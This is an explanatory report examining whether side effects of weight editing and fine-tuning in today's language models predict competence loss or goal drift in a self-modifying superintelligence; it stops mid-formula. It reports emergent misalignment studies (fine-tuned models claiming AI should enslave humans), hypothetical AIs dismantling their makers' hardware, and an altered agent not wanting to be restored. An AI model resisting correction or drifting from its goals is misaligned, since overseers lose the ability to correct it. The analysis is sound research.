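# Do the side effects of editing today's neural networks predict the risks of self-modification by a superintelligence?

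## The question and the terms it needs

Model editing techniques change a language model's output about a particular fact without retraining the model from scratch. A language model is the kind of AI system behind chatbots. An engineer might edit one when a country elects a new president and the model's answers still name the old one. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested what else such edits change. They applied an editing method called KN to LLaMA-1, a Meta model with seven billion adjustable numbers. A single edit altered less than one per cent of those numbers, but afterwards the model scored close to zero on all eight tests, including one of school arithmetic problems unrelated to the edited fact.

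KN is an extreme case. ROME, another method in the same experiments, weakened the model's abilities gradually over many edits. Many writers on AI risk expect that an AI far more capable than its makers would start improving itself. If that AI is a neural network, as LLaMA-1 is, improving itself could mean changing the same kind of numbers that KN and ROME change. A small change can make a present-day model lose its ability to do arithmetic. Is that evidence that a large change would make the more capable system lose something it needs?

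### Weights, edits and fine-tuning

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations on lists of numbers. A typical layer of a language model takes a list x, multiplies it by a table of numbers W, and applies a fixed function φ to the product. The output, h = φ(Wx), goes to the next layer. The entries in tables such as W are called weights. They start out random, and training adjusts them. During training, the model takes in some text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The training program works out, for each weight, whether raising or lowering it would have made the actual next word more probable, and moves it slightly in that direction. After many repetitions, the weights contain the model's grammar, facts and arithmetic, but none of them is labelled with what it does.

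A weight edit is a direct, targeted change to some of these numbers. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes how one method, ROME, looks for the layer that seems to store a fact and then makes a "rank-one" change to that layer's table. The new table is W + uvᵀ, where W is the old table and u and v are two lists of numbers that the method picks to suit the fact. For an input x, the change adds (v·x)u to the layer's result. But the layer uses the same table for every input, on every subject, so any input for which v·x isn't zero gets some of the new fact mixed into its result, though usually very little.

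A side effect is a change in a network's abilities or behaviour that the editor did not intend. When Yang and colleagues used the editing method ROME to insert the fact that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter into GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, the model stopped producing coherent text and did little better than guessing on standard tests. A side effect this severe, where a model fails at nearly every task, is usually called collapse.

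Fine-tuning, by contrast, resumes training on a smaller set of new examples, or with a reward for some wanted behaviour, and can change every weight in the model. The engineer chooses the examples but does not directly choose which weights change. LoRA, a low-rank variant that needs less computation, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction that is added to them. In *MedKIT* (2026), a comparison across five models, the editing methods that made large changes to the weights did the most damage outside the subject being taught, while low-rank fine-tuning and add-on memories preserved general behaviour much better.

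Engineers can also leave the weights alone and change the program around the model: the instructions it reads first, the tools it can call, and the documents it can look up. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared weight edits with a simple system that stores new facts as text and gives the model the relevant ones along with each question. After a full run of edits to an eight-billion-weight Llama model, the lookup system gave the updated answer 84 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for AlphaEdit, the best of the weight editors, and zero for ROME. The lookup system is slower to answer because the model has more to read. An agent could also improve itself this way without damaging its weights, but its underlying network would stay the same.

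### Why an agent would change itself, and why it might hesitate

*Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine* (Good, 1966) describes a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and this report uses that description as its definition of superintelligence. A self-modifier is an agent that changes its own weights, code or training to become more capable. It may not be a superintelligence. A superintelligence could also avoid modifying itself by building a successor, a separately trained system that carries on its work.

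We might expect an AI to modify itself because greater ability helps with almost any aim. Better planning would help a machine whose goal is to make paper clips, and it would also help one whose goal is to cure malaria. Peter Salib's *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) notes that most forecasts of AI risk therefore assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so as far as it could. Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2009) describes both this benefit and an opposing risk. An agent that makes its own algorithms more efficient performs better from then on, but if it slightly alters its goals by mistake, it may act badly by its present standards for just as long. Omohundro concluded that such systems would want to understand themselves in detail before changing anything.

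Whether a self-modification is worth trying depends on whether the agent can detect and reverse a failure. Suppose a modification fails with probability p. If it succeeds, the agent gains g every year, and if it fails, the agent loses c every year. Over T years, the modification has an expected value of T[(1 − p)g − pc]. A longer future raises the stakes but doesn't change whether this value is positive or negative. If the agent can notice a failure and reverse it after a short time t, the expected loss shrinks from pcT to pct. Over a long enough future, almost any modification with a fair chance of success then becomes worth trying.

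This report distinguishes two kinds of mistake, loss of competence and goal drift. Loss of competence means that a model can no longer do things it could do before, as happened to LLaMA-1. Goal drift means that an agent, or its successor, pursues different goals after a modification than the agent did before. Goals can drift without any loss of ability. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of an AI that starts with something like curiosity, thinks it over, and replaces the drive with a more efficient calculation of what information is worth.

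The difference affects the chances of repair. An agent that has become worse at arithmetic but keeps its old aims still has a reason to restore the earlier version, provided it can tell that something is wrong. If its aims have changed, it no longer has that reason, because restoring the old version would defeat its new aims. Salib's argument is almost entirely about goals. In his central illustration, a paper-clip machine builds a more capable machine to collect steel, and the steel collector begins to dismantle the hardware its maker runs on. Neither machine loses competence, and Salib grants at the outset that self-improvement may not be technically difficult. The experiments on edited models bear on the technical difficulty he sets aside. What follows is therefore mainly about competence, and it discusses goals where a way of protecting competence would put them at risk.

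### Seed AI and the networks that came instead

Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than people could. He expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and declined to guess what principles its successors would use. He suggested that the first machine's designers might not need a detailed theory of meaning, because the network would largely handle meaning for them. Today's language models have confirmed this, but a designer who leaves meaning to the network does not learn how the network does this.

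By about 2000, people who wrote about self-improvement had a different picture of it. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, proposed reaching smarter-than-human intelligence through a "seed AI", an AI that improves itself until it can decide what to do next. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, defined the term as an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement, where each improvement helps with the next. At the lowest of the stages he described, the program only speeds up its own code, as a compiler does. Later it understands what a piece of code is for, then invents and tests new algorithms, and finally it can trace the steps from an abstract idea of intelligence down to its own source code. He thought a young seed AI would need its programmers' help, working on small parts of itself with simple measures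 of success that they supplied.

Omohundro gave a similar description, published by Self-Aware Systems (2007), of a system that models its own program, programming language and hardware, and can change every aspect of itself. In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued over how fast such self-modification could proceed. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team built tools for building better tools but never became radically productive. Hanson argued that useful tools require thousands of small insights from a large community.

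The 2002 essay gives a biological example that bears directly on side effects. The genetic code uses 64 three-letter "words" for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, which leaves room to give a spare word a new meaning. Evolution has not done so, Yudkowsky wrote, because so much already depends on the present meanings. Reassigning one word would wreck nearly everything built on it unless millions of other changes across the genome happened at the same moment. Evolution cannot coordinate changes like that, but human designers routinely do. A seed AI could too, since it could see what depended on what and change it all together.

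That optimism assumed ordinary source code, written and organised so that a reader could follow it. Seed AI's proponents knew that other designs might be harder to improve. The entry *Seed AI* on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, warns that neural networks and evolutionary algorithms "may have a much harder time" working out how to improve themselves. Neural networks then became the leading approach to AI. The program that runs a language model is short, and almost all of the model's knowledge is stored in its weights. Such an AI could read all of its source code and learn almost nothing about how it does arithmetic, and some writers have concluded that deep learning rules out seed AI.

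### The inference in four premises

The step from edited language models to a self-modifying superintelligence needs four premises:

1. Changes to the weights of today's networks damage abilities that nobody meant to touch.
2. The cause lies in how learned networks store what they know, and better tools would not remove it.
3. A superintelligence would still be such a network, and would improve itself by altering it.
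4. It could not find and undo the damage before relying on the result.

If all four premises hold, a superintelligence that modifies itself runs a serious risk of harming its own abilities. If any one fails, the inference fails, though the conclusion might still be true for another reason. Four independent premises, each with an 80 per cent chance of being true, would have about a 41 per cent chance of all being true. These premises are probably not independent, because entanglement, where many abilities depend on the same weights, would support premise 2 and also make the damage in premise 4 harder to trace.

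Premise 1 is the easiest to test, and the evidence for it extends beyond arithmetic. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) reports that editing a Llama model with seven billion weights affected its world knowledge, mathematics, reading and reasoning roughly equally.

The same experiments do not settle premise 2. Gu and colleagues attribute the harm to editing methods that change the weights too much, and they reduced it by discarding the less important part of each change. Ren and colleagues argue that the network itself is the cause, because some directions in its internal representations carry such a weak signal that even a slight disturbance overwhelms it. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) traces some of the most dramatic evidence, ROME's single-edit collapses, partly to an irregularity in the method's official code.

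Premises 3 and 4 concern a system that does not exist, so experiments can provide only indirect evidence about them. For example, in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026), Anand made 1,000 edits in a row to a seven-billion-weight Qwen model, using a cautious form of LoRA. The model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, stayed the same to four decimal places. Anand also measured how strongly the model preferred its own remembered answer to one asserted in a supplied document, on facts that no edit had touched. The spread of that preference across facts fell by 36 per cent. The model had become less discriminating about which documents to believe, and a self-modifier that relied on an exam like MMLU would have missed the damage. But Anand found it with a test designed for the purpose, and a superintelligence could presumably devise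 such tests too.

The main replies bear on different premises. The objection that present editing tools are crude counts against premise 2, since better tools might leave no damage to explain. The claim that entanglement is inherent to learned networks supports premise 2 and would extend the problem to any agent built from one. The suggestion that a superintelligence would train a successor counts against premise 3 but introduces a new risk of goal drift. The reply that it would understand its own weights counts against premise 4. *If Anyone Builds It* gives this reply, granting that today's AIs do not understand their own weights but expecting that later ones may. Tests, copies and backups also count against premise 4, because an agent can go back to a saved version without knowing what went wrong. The point that weaker self-modifiers would come first supports premise 4 for those systems,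 even if the premise is false of a superintelligence.

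## What edits and fine-tuning damage in today's models

Premise 1 is that changing a network's weights damages abilities that nobody meant to touch. The severity of the damage varies widely between experiments. In some, changing one fact left nearly everything else intact. In others, the same small change made the model unable to finish a sentence, and sometimes the harm appeared only after several thousand changes. The arithmetic of a weight edit explains part of this variation.

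### How a rank-one edit works

Many later editing methods build on ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They designed it after tracing where a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal signals. Then they added random noise to the subject's name, which tended to spoil the answer, and restored the original signals one at a time to see which ones brought the correct answer back. Apart from signals in the last layers just before the answer, the ones that helped most came from the middle layers as the model processed the end of the subject's name.

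Each of those layers contains two tables of weights. The first turns the incoming signal into a long list of numbers, which Meng and colleagues call a key, k. The second table, W, multiplies the key to give another list, the value Wk, which later layers use. The key for "Space Needle" leads to a value from which later layers can produce "Seattle". To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME has to make the same key lead to a different value.

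It does this in three steps. It runs the model on about 50 short random texts that end in the subject's name and averages the resulting keys, which gives k∗. It then searches for a value, v∗, that makes the model answer "Paris" when v∗ replaces the layer's normal output. The search also penalises changes in how the model completes the phrase "Space Needle is a", so that the model goes on treating it as the same sort of thing. The last step changes the second table:

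W′ = W + (v∗ − Wk∗)(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

Here W is the old table and W′ the new one, and v∗ − Wk∗ is the difference between the value the editor wants and the one the layer gives now. C records which directions keys usually take. Meng and colleagues estimated it by running Wikipedia text through the model, multiplying each key by its own transpose, and combining the results. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and the superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The bottom of the fraction is a single number that scales the change so that W′k∗ = v∗.

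The same formula gives the effect on every other fact. Take a bystander, a fact with key k that nobody wanted to change. Its value moves by

(v∗ − Wk∗) × (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

The first part is the full edit, and the fraction is the share of it that the bystander receives.

Suppose that all keys have the same length and that C is the identity matrix, so it drops out of the formula. The fraction is then the cosine of the angle between the two keys, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A bystander whose key has a cosine of 0.1 with k∗ moves by a tenth of the edit. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.03 (1/√1,000), so one edit moves a random bystander by about 3 per cent of the edit. Movements from unrelated edits partly cancel out, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of edits.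 After 1,000 edits, the total is about √1,000 × 0.03, or roughly 1, which means the bystander has moved about as far as an edited fact.

A well-estimated C can do much better. In a two-dimensional layer that stores only two facts, with keys (3, 1) and (3, −1), the cosine between the keys is 0.8, so without C, an edit to the first fact would move the second by 80 per cent of the edit. Here C has 18 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its inverse shrinks the direction the keys share much more than the direction in which they differ, so the edit no longer moves the second fact. But this works perfectly only if the layer has at least as many dimensions as it has independent keys to protect. A language model produces far more keys than any of its layers has dimensions, so ROME can keep the disturbance small on average but cannot remove it.

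A value can also move some way before the model's answer changes. In *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented facts linking 200 entities through 50 relations, so that after each ROME edit they could check every fact the model had been trained on. They compared facts that shared the edited fact's subject with facts that shared only its relation. If the edit changed the capital of France, for example, France's currency would be a same-subject fact and Spain's capital a same-relation fact. In one 24-layer model, the edits moved same-subject facts by 7.3 units on average and same-relation facts by 5.7. Despite this fairly small difference, the model kept its original answer for only 36 per cent of the same-subject facts, compared with 99 per cent of the same-relation facts. Damage may therefore build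 up for a while before any test detects it.

### What a single edit damages

In full-sized models too, edits are most likely to disturb other facts about the same subject. In *Latent Knowledge Scalpel*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) made single edits to Llama-2-7B, Meta's seven-billion-weight model, and then asked about other features of the same person or thing. After a ROME edit, the model gave the same answer as before 59 per cent of the time. The figure was 53 per cent for MEMIT, a relative of ROME that can insert many facts at once, and 74 per cent for the newer AlphaEdit. Even Liu and colleagues' own editor scored only 76 per cent. A changed answer is not always wrong, so the share of answers that changed is an upper limit on the harm.

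Edits do less damage to facts about different subjects. Meng and colleagues compiled CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements for testing editing methods, with prompts about neighbouring subjects (for the Space Needle, other things in Seattle). GPT-J gave the true answer a higher probability than the false one on 83 per cent of the neighbouring prompts before editing and 79 per cent after a ROME edit. Meng and colleagues also inserted into GPT-2 XL the false statement that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The model described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer both before and after the ROME edit. When the same edit was made with two other methods, KE and MEND, the model described Millikan as a medical scientist.

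None of these measures would reveal a loss of arithmetic or grammar. Gu and colleagues tested for such losses using four editors (KN, MEND, ROME and MEMIT), three models of up to seven billion weights, and eight tasks that included arithmetic, summarising, dialogue and judging sentiment. KN, the editor that disabled LLaMA-1 with one edit, picks out neurons that seem to express a fact and adds to their weights. Gu and colleagues also found that the gentler ROME changes much of the table it edits. In GPT-2 XL, one edit aimed at a single fact altered a fifth of the numbers in the table by more than 7.7 per cent, and after 15 edits that share reached 73 per cent.

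Yang and colleagues counted how often a single ROME edit makes a model collapse. They inserted one CounterFact statement at a time, always starting from the original weights, and measured the model's perplexity on ordinary text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words that a model is choosing between. It was about 50 for unedited GPT-J, and they treated anything above 1,000 as collapse. By that measure, 85 edits caused collapse in GPT-J, 77 in GPT-2 XL and 21 in Llama-2-7B. Given the size of CounterFact, that is about 0.4 per cent of edits for GPT-J and 0.1 per cent for Llama-2-7B. No edits from ZsRE, another standard set of facts, caused GPT-J to collapse.

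The collapses were severe when they happened. After the worst edit, GPT-J had a perplexity of 184,391. Its accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical sense, fell from 75 to 52 per cent, where guessing gives 50. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, it fell from 61 per cent to zero. In the two GPT models, most of the edits that caused collapses had a single common word as their subject, such as "Canada" or "Minecraft".

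These findings are partly out of date, because a fault in ROME's official code explains part of them. They still show that a change to one table can disable a whole network. Yang and colleagues found that the edit that made Llama-2-7B collapse was confined to one table but changed its numbers far more than an edit that left the model healthy.

### From a hundred edits to ten thousand

An agent trying to improve itself would probably need many changes, so sequential editing, where edits accumulate in the same network, is the more relevant test. Researchers disagree about how quickly the damage grows, even over the first hundred edits. Yang and colleagues made 107 CounterFact edits to Llama-2-7B, leaving out the ones they knew to be dangerous. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* reports the same model's scores after 100 CounterFact edits. Both studies tested the model on the MMLU exam,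 where guessing scores 0.25, but Yang and colleagues used only four of the 57 subjects.

| Editor | MMLU after 107 edits, Yang and colleagues | MMLU after 100 edits, *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| ROME | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| MEMIT | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| MEND | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 0.28 | not tested |

ROME did no harm in one of the two sets of results and destroyed the model in the other, while MEND, which trains a second network to predict the right weight changes, did almost the reverse. The score of zero is worse than guessing because the model had stopped giving usable answers. On a test question about a program's downloads over three months, the unedited model correctly answered 366. After 50 ROME edits it answered 9, and after 100 it printed "4." over and over.

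Different settings are a likelier cause than an unlucky choice of facts. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* warns that each method's settings can strongly affect the edited model. Only 21 single edits are known to collapse this model, so a random hundred statements would include one of them about one time in eleven. The decline was also gradual, from 0.46 to 0.44 after 20 edits and 0.27 after 50, so a single bad edit probably didn't cause it. An editing method can also leave a model's abilities intact because its edits fail. When Yang and colleagues tried 107 dangerous edits on GPT-2 XL with MEMIT, the model didn't collapse, but only 23 of the edits took effect.

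*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* also concludes that larger models suffer fewer side effects. That would matter for any forecast about far larger systems, but the paper's scores give the claim little support. Among the Pythia models, which share a design but differ in size, ten ROME edits left the one-billion-weight model's MMLU score unchanged, while the 12-billion-weight model's score fell from 0.26 to 0.03. All of these models scored close to 0.25 before editing, the score expected from guessing, so they had little knowledge to lose.

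The evidence on thousands of edits mostly concerns MEMIT and AlphaEdit. MEMIT computes the edits for a batch of facts together and spreads the change over several layers. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in 20 rounds of 100. The model's general abilities held steady for ten rounds, then declined quickly, and were almost gone by the twentieth. One would expect this pattern if values drift for a while before answers start to change.

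The collapse came sooner than we would expect from the simple calculation with random keys. Each key in Llama-3-8B's edited layers has 14,336 numbers, so if the keys overlapped only at random, it would take about 14,000 edits to move an unedited fact's value as far as one edit moves the value of its target. Real keys probably overlap more than random ones, or else the model fails well before its values have moved that far.

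AlphaEdit adds a step that removes the part of each change that would act on the keys of a large sample of existing facts. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) compared the method with MEMIT after 2,000 sequential edits to Llama-3-8B. The model preferred the new fact to the old one in 99 per cent of cases with AlphaEdit and 66 per cent with MEMIT. On facts about neighbouring subjects, which the edits were not aimed at, its score fell from 89 per cent to 68 with AlphaEdit and to 52 with MEMIT, where guessing would give 50. The results also depended on the model. In GPT-J, MEMIT's edits took effect 99 per cent of the time, and the score on neighbouring subjects fell less, from 83 to 64.

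Counts of edits are hard to compare across experiments, partly because experiments batch edits differently. Editing 100 facts in one batch changes the weights once, whereas editing them one at a time changes the weights 100 times. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Llama-2-7B scored zero on every ability test after 500 MEMIT edits made one at a time. Zhang and colleagues edited in batches, and Llama-3-8B still performed well after 1,000 edits, though the difference between the models may also have contributed. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), Llama models scored zero on general-knowledge questions and school arithmetic after only 100 sequential medical edits with MEMIT, but kept most of their abilities with AlphaEdit.

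AlphaEdit's protection has limits too. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed most of its published results and then continued to 10,000 edits. Performance was stable up to about 3,000 edits and got worse from about 5,000. By the end, Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU questions had fallen from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1, and its score on yes-or-no reading questions from over 0.8 to below 0.1. It also got worse at distinguishing dangerous requests, which it should refuse, from harmless ones that sound alarming. The share of GPT-J's edits that held dropped to 48 per cent at 5,000 edits but was back at 98 per cent at 10,000, and Suresh and Hariharan could not say whether this recovery was real. GPT-J and GPT-2 XL lost less general ability than Llama-3-8B, but they had started with much less.

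In the same study, after only 2,000 edits, scores based on answer probabilities matched the published ones, but the edited models often generated incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan found a fault in the code that generates text, but correcting it did not solve the problem. They could not determine whether the remaining incoherence came from another fault or from real damage caused by the edits. If the edits did cause it, AlphaEdit can safely make fewer edits than its scores suggest.

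Inserting all the facts at once doesn't avoid the limit. Liu and colleagues used AlphaEdit to insert up to 10,000 facts simultaneously into Llama-2-7B. The model gave the new answer 94 per cent of the time with 1,000 facts and 12 per cent with 10,000. For Mistral-7B, the figure at 10,000 was 0.1 per cent. With MEMIT, the figure was between 38 and 39 per cent on both models. With thousands of facts, both editors also made the models substantially worse at arithmetic, judging sentiment and working out whether one sentence follows from another.

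Part of the reason is that AlphaEdit works from only a sample of the existing facts. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) explains that this makes the protection approximate, so each edit slightly affects other knowledge. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that most editing methods still perform poorly when they make 6,000 edits to Llama-3-8B one at a time, although its own method does better. Since 2022, researchers have raised the number of edits a model can take from dozens to thousands, but they have not shown that the number can grow without limit.

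### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning can do even more damage than a weight edit when the training material is very narrow. Meng and colleagues taught GPT-J single facts by fine-tuning one of its layers. The model learned every fact, but its score on neighbouring subjects fell from 83 to 10 per cent. Limiting how far each weight could move kept that score at 79 per cent, but the model then recognised the new fact in a different wording only 48 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent without the limit.

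Limiting weight changes did not prevent damage over a longer run of edits. Yang and colleagues' 107-edit experiment used fine-tuning with such a limit, on ordinary facts. Llama-2-7B's accuracy at supplying the last word of a passage fell from 68 per cent to 0.02 per cent, and its scores on two question-answering tests fell to almost zero. This is an unusually harsh way to fine-tune, because the model is trained on one fact until it learns it, then on the next, whereas engineers normally train on many varied examples together.

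Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects far from the fine-tuning material, while the model remains fluent. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming exchanges in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were what they call misaligned, such as harmful advice or a statement that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers.

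In the control experiments, training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. So the insecure code alone was not responsible. The model seems to have learned something more general from the examples, perhaps that the assistant in them is the kind that harms its users, and applied it elsewhere.

Later experiments made the effect stronger and simpler to produce. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, reckless financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. Up to 40 per cent of the models' answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, and 99 per cent were coherent. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. They also produced it in a larger model with a single rank-one LoRA correction,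 which adds the same kind of term, uvᵀ, to a table of weights as a ROME edit does. Here u and v were set by training, and the model's behaviour changed across many subjects.

Emergent misalignment is fairly easy to reverse once someone has noticed it. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) restored normal behaviour by fine-tuning an affected model on a few hundred harmless examples. But an agent that had changed in this way might not want to be restored. Emergent misalignment is therefore more relevant to goal drift than to loss of competence, although it is debatable whether a chatbot's answers to odd questions amount to goals.

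### How much of premise 1 holds

As worded, premise 1 is true. The most common damage is to other facts about the edited subject, and one edit often causes it. A single edit rarely makes a model collapse. ROME did so in fewer than one in 200 CounterFact edits, even with the fault in its code, and KN's failures are due to its being an unusually poor editor. Models usually lose general abilities such as arithmetic and reading only after many edits, from a few dozen in the worst ROME results to about 5,000 with AlphaEdit. In fine-tuning, the number of changes matters less than what the examples teach and how varied they are.

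The editing experiments used models with at most 12 billion weights, most of them released between 2019 and 2024. Their results on the effect of model size are too inconsistent to extend to the strongest models of 2026. The damage that takes thousands of edits to appear is the most relevant to a self-modifying superintelligence, which would have little use for changing one fact. Better editing methods have delayed this kind of damage the most, so the argument now depends on whether they can keep delaying it.

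## Whether the damage comes from crude tools

Premise 2 is that the damage comes from how learned networks store what they know, and that better tools would not remove it. The rival explanation is that today's editing methods are bad. Most results so far do little to decide between the two, because we would expect damaged models under either explanation.

Side effects like those in GPT-J and Llama-2-7B tell us little about whether entanglement is inherent to learned networks or only the editing tools are at fault. Suppose we start out thinking the two explanations equally likely, and that such side effects would be 95 per cent likely if entanglement is inherent and 90 per cent likely if only the tools are at fault. By Bayes' rule, seeing the side effects then raises the probability of inherent entanglement from 50 per cent to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 per cent.

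A more informative experiment would give the editor a complete account of how the network produces the behaviour in question. Damage might still be 80 per cent likely if entanglement is inherent, but only 10 per cent likely if the tools had been the problem. Finding damage would then raise the probability of inherent entanglement to 0.80/(0.80 + 0.10), or about 89 per cent, and finding none would lower it to about 18 per cent. These numbers are illustrative. How much a finding of damage changes the probability depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods, which is close to 1 in the earlier case and 8 in this one.

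None of the editing methods described so far was based on a complete account of the model it changed. Researchers have found particular faults in editing methods, repaired them, and measured how much damage was left. This is a weaker test than editing with such an account, but it is still useful.

### The fault in ROME

The clearest case is the sudden collapse that Yang and colleagues found after single ROME edits. ROME's formula divides the change to the weights by k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗, where k∗ is the subject's averaged key. Because the same key appears on both sides, this number is a kind of squared length and stays well above zero. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* reports that the official code used the averaged key on one side and the key for the subject with no text in front of it on the other. Two different keys can be almost at right angles, which makes the product close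 to zero.

Suppose both keys have length 1 and C is the identity matrix. The correct denominator is 1. If the angle between the keys is 89 degrees, the faulty denominator is about 0.017, which makes the edit 57 times too large. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for edits that caused collapse and 9.60 for ordinary edits. The numerator was only about twice as large for the edits that caused collapse.

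The same paper explains why most of the dangerous subjects were single words such as "Canada". GPT-2 XL and GPT-J process each word using only that word and the ones before it. The first word of a prompt therefore has no context, and its internal signals look quite unlike those of later words. If the subject is the first word, its bare key has this unusual form but its averaged key does not. Llama models put a special marker before every text, so the subject never comes first. Without the marker, these models collapsed on such subjects too. Llama-2-7B's own 21 collapses, which remain unexplained, instead involved subjects that ended in a full stop. The same edits did no harm to four other models.

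The repair used the averaged key throughout. Among the edits that had caused collapse, the worst perplexity in GPT-2 XL fell from 26,085 to 71, compared with 69 for the unedited model. But only 5 per cent of these edits now took effect, because the test questions still began with the subject and so produced the unusual key. When random text was placed before the question, all of them took effect, but only 17 per cent still worked when the question was reworded.

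Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024, *Rebuilding ROME*) independently found the same fault. They tested the repaired method by making 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, first separately and then in sequence.

| Version of ROME | How the edits were made | New fact preferred | Neighbouring facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | each on a fresh model | 99.9% | 75.8% |
| Repaired | each on a fresh model | 99.7% | 80.6% |
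| Original code | 5,000 in sequence | 62.4% | 52.1% |
| Repaired | 5,000 in sequence | 97.9% | 59.5% |

The repair removed the sudden collapses, and nearly all the new facts survived the sequence. On neighbouring facts, however, the repaired method still lost about two thirds of the model's margin over the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Gupta and colleagues also saw general abilities decline gradually at scale, which they call an inherent limitation of ROME. The single-edit collapses are the most dramatic evidence in this field, but they therefore have almost no bearing on premise 2. The slow damage is better evidence because it continued after the fault was repaired.

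### Confining edits to unused directions

AlphaEdit was meant to stop the slow damage too. It makes changes only along directions that existing knowledge does not use, known as the null space of that knowledge. Suppose a layer's keys have three numbers each, and every key worth preserving has the form (a, b, 0). An edit that responds only to the third number leaves those keys' values unchanged, however large the edit is. It can still give the key (1, 1, 1) any new value.

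If (1, 1, 1) must also keep its value, the preserved keys span all three dimensions and the layer is full, so any further change to the table disturbs at least one preserved key. In general, if a layer's keys have n dimensions and r of them are already in use, the layer has room for n − r independent new keys. *ManiEdit* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this bound for a method that protects each earlier edit as it goes. In the paper's main experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a layer with 18,944 dimensions received 500 edits, each a passage of text, which needed 1,427 keys. At that rate, independent keys would fill the layer after about 6,600 passages, even if the model's original knowledge took up no room.

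In practice the original knowledge uses every direction at least slightly, so AlphaEdit needs a threshold below which a direction counts as free. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *FisherEdit* that the default threshold protects only a few dozen of the thousands of directions in Llama-3-8B. When they switched the protection off, the results hardly changed. Most of AlphaEdit's stability came from a separate part of the method, a penalty on the size of each change. When they made this penalty very weak, successive changes grew by many orders of magnitude and the model's performance collapsed.

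Protecting more directions preserved neighbouring facts better, but far fewer edits took effect. The directions that carried the old knowledge evidently also carried part of what the edits needed, which is some evidence for entanglement. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because protecting a whole direction is crude, and a finer tool might separate the old knowledge from what the edits needed.

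Suresh and Hariharan's results from running AlphaEdit for 10,000 edits are also hard to assign to one explanation. After 5,000 edits, all four models they tested preferred the new fact only 48 or 49 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. They suggest that the null space had filled up. But a full null space should stay full, and GPT-J appeared to recover by 10,000 edits. The *FisherEdit* result also makes their suggestion less likely, because the protected part of the space was so small.

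Some of AlphaEdit's failures clearly come from the tool. On Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, 2,000 edits had almost no effect, and on Google's Gemma-2 only 45 per cent of them held. Suresh and Hariharan trace the Gemma failure to a step that rescales the layer's output after the edit, which AlphaEdit's formula leaves out. They think Phi-3 failed because it merges tables of weights that the method treats as separate. On the similarly sized Qwen2.5-3B, which has neither feature, 99.8 per cent of the edits held and the score on neighbouring facts fell only from 84 to 80 per cent. An editor that understood each design would presumably avoid the Phi-3 and Gemma-2 failures.

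### What newer methods achieve

*FisherEdit* introduces a method of the same name that protects individual weights instead of whole directions. It first estimates how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight, a quantity called Fisher information. To do this, it runs 1,000 exam questions through the model, calculates how strongly each weight affects the error on each question, and averages the squares. Each edit then minimises its own error plus the penalty

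λ Σ Fᵢⱼ Δᵢⱼ²

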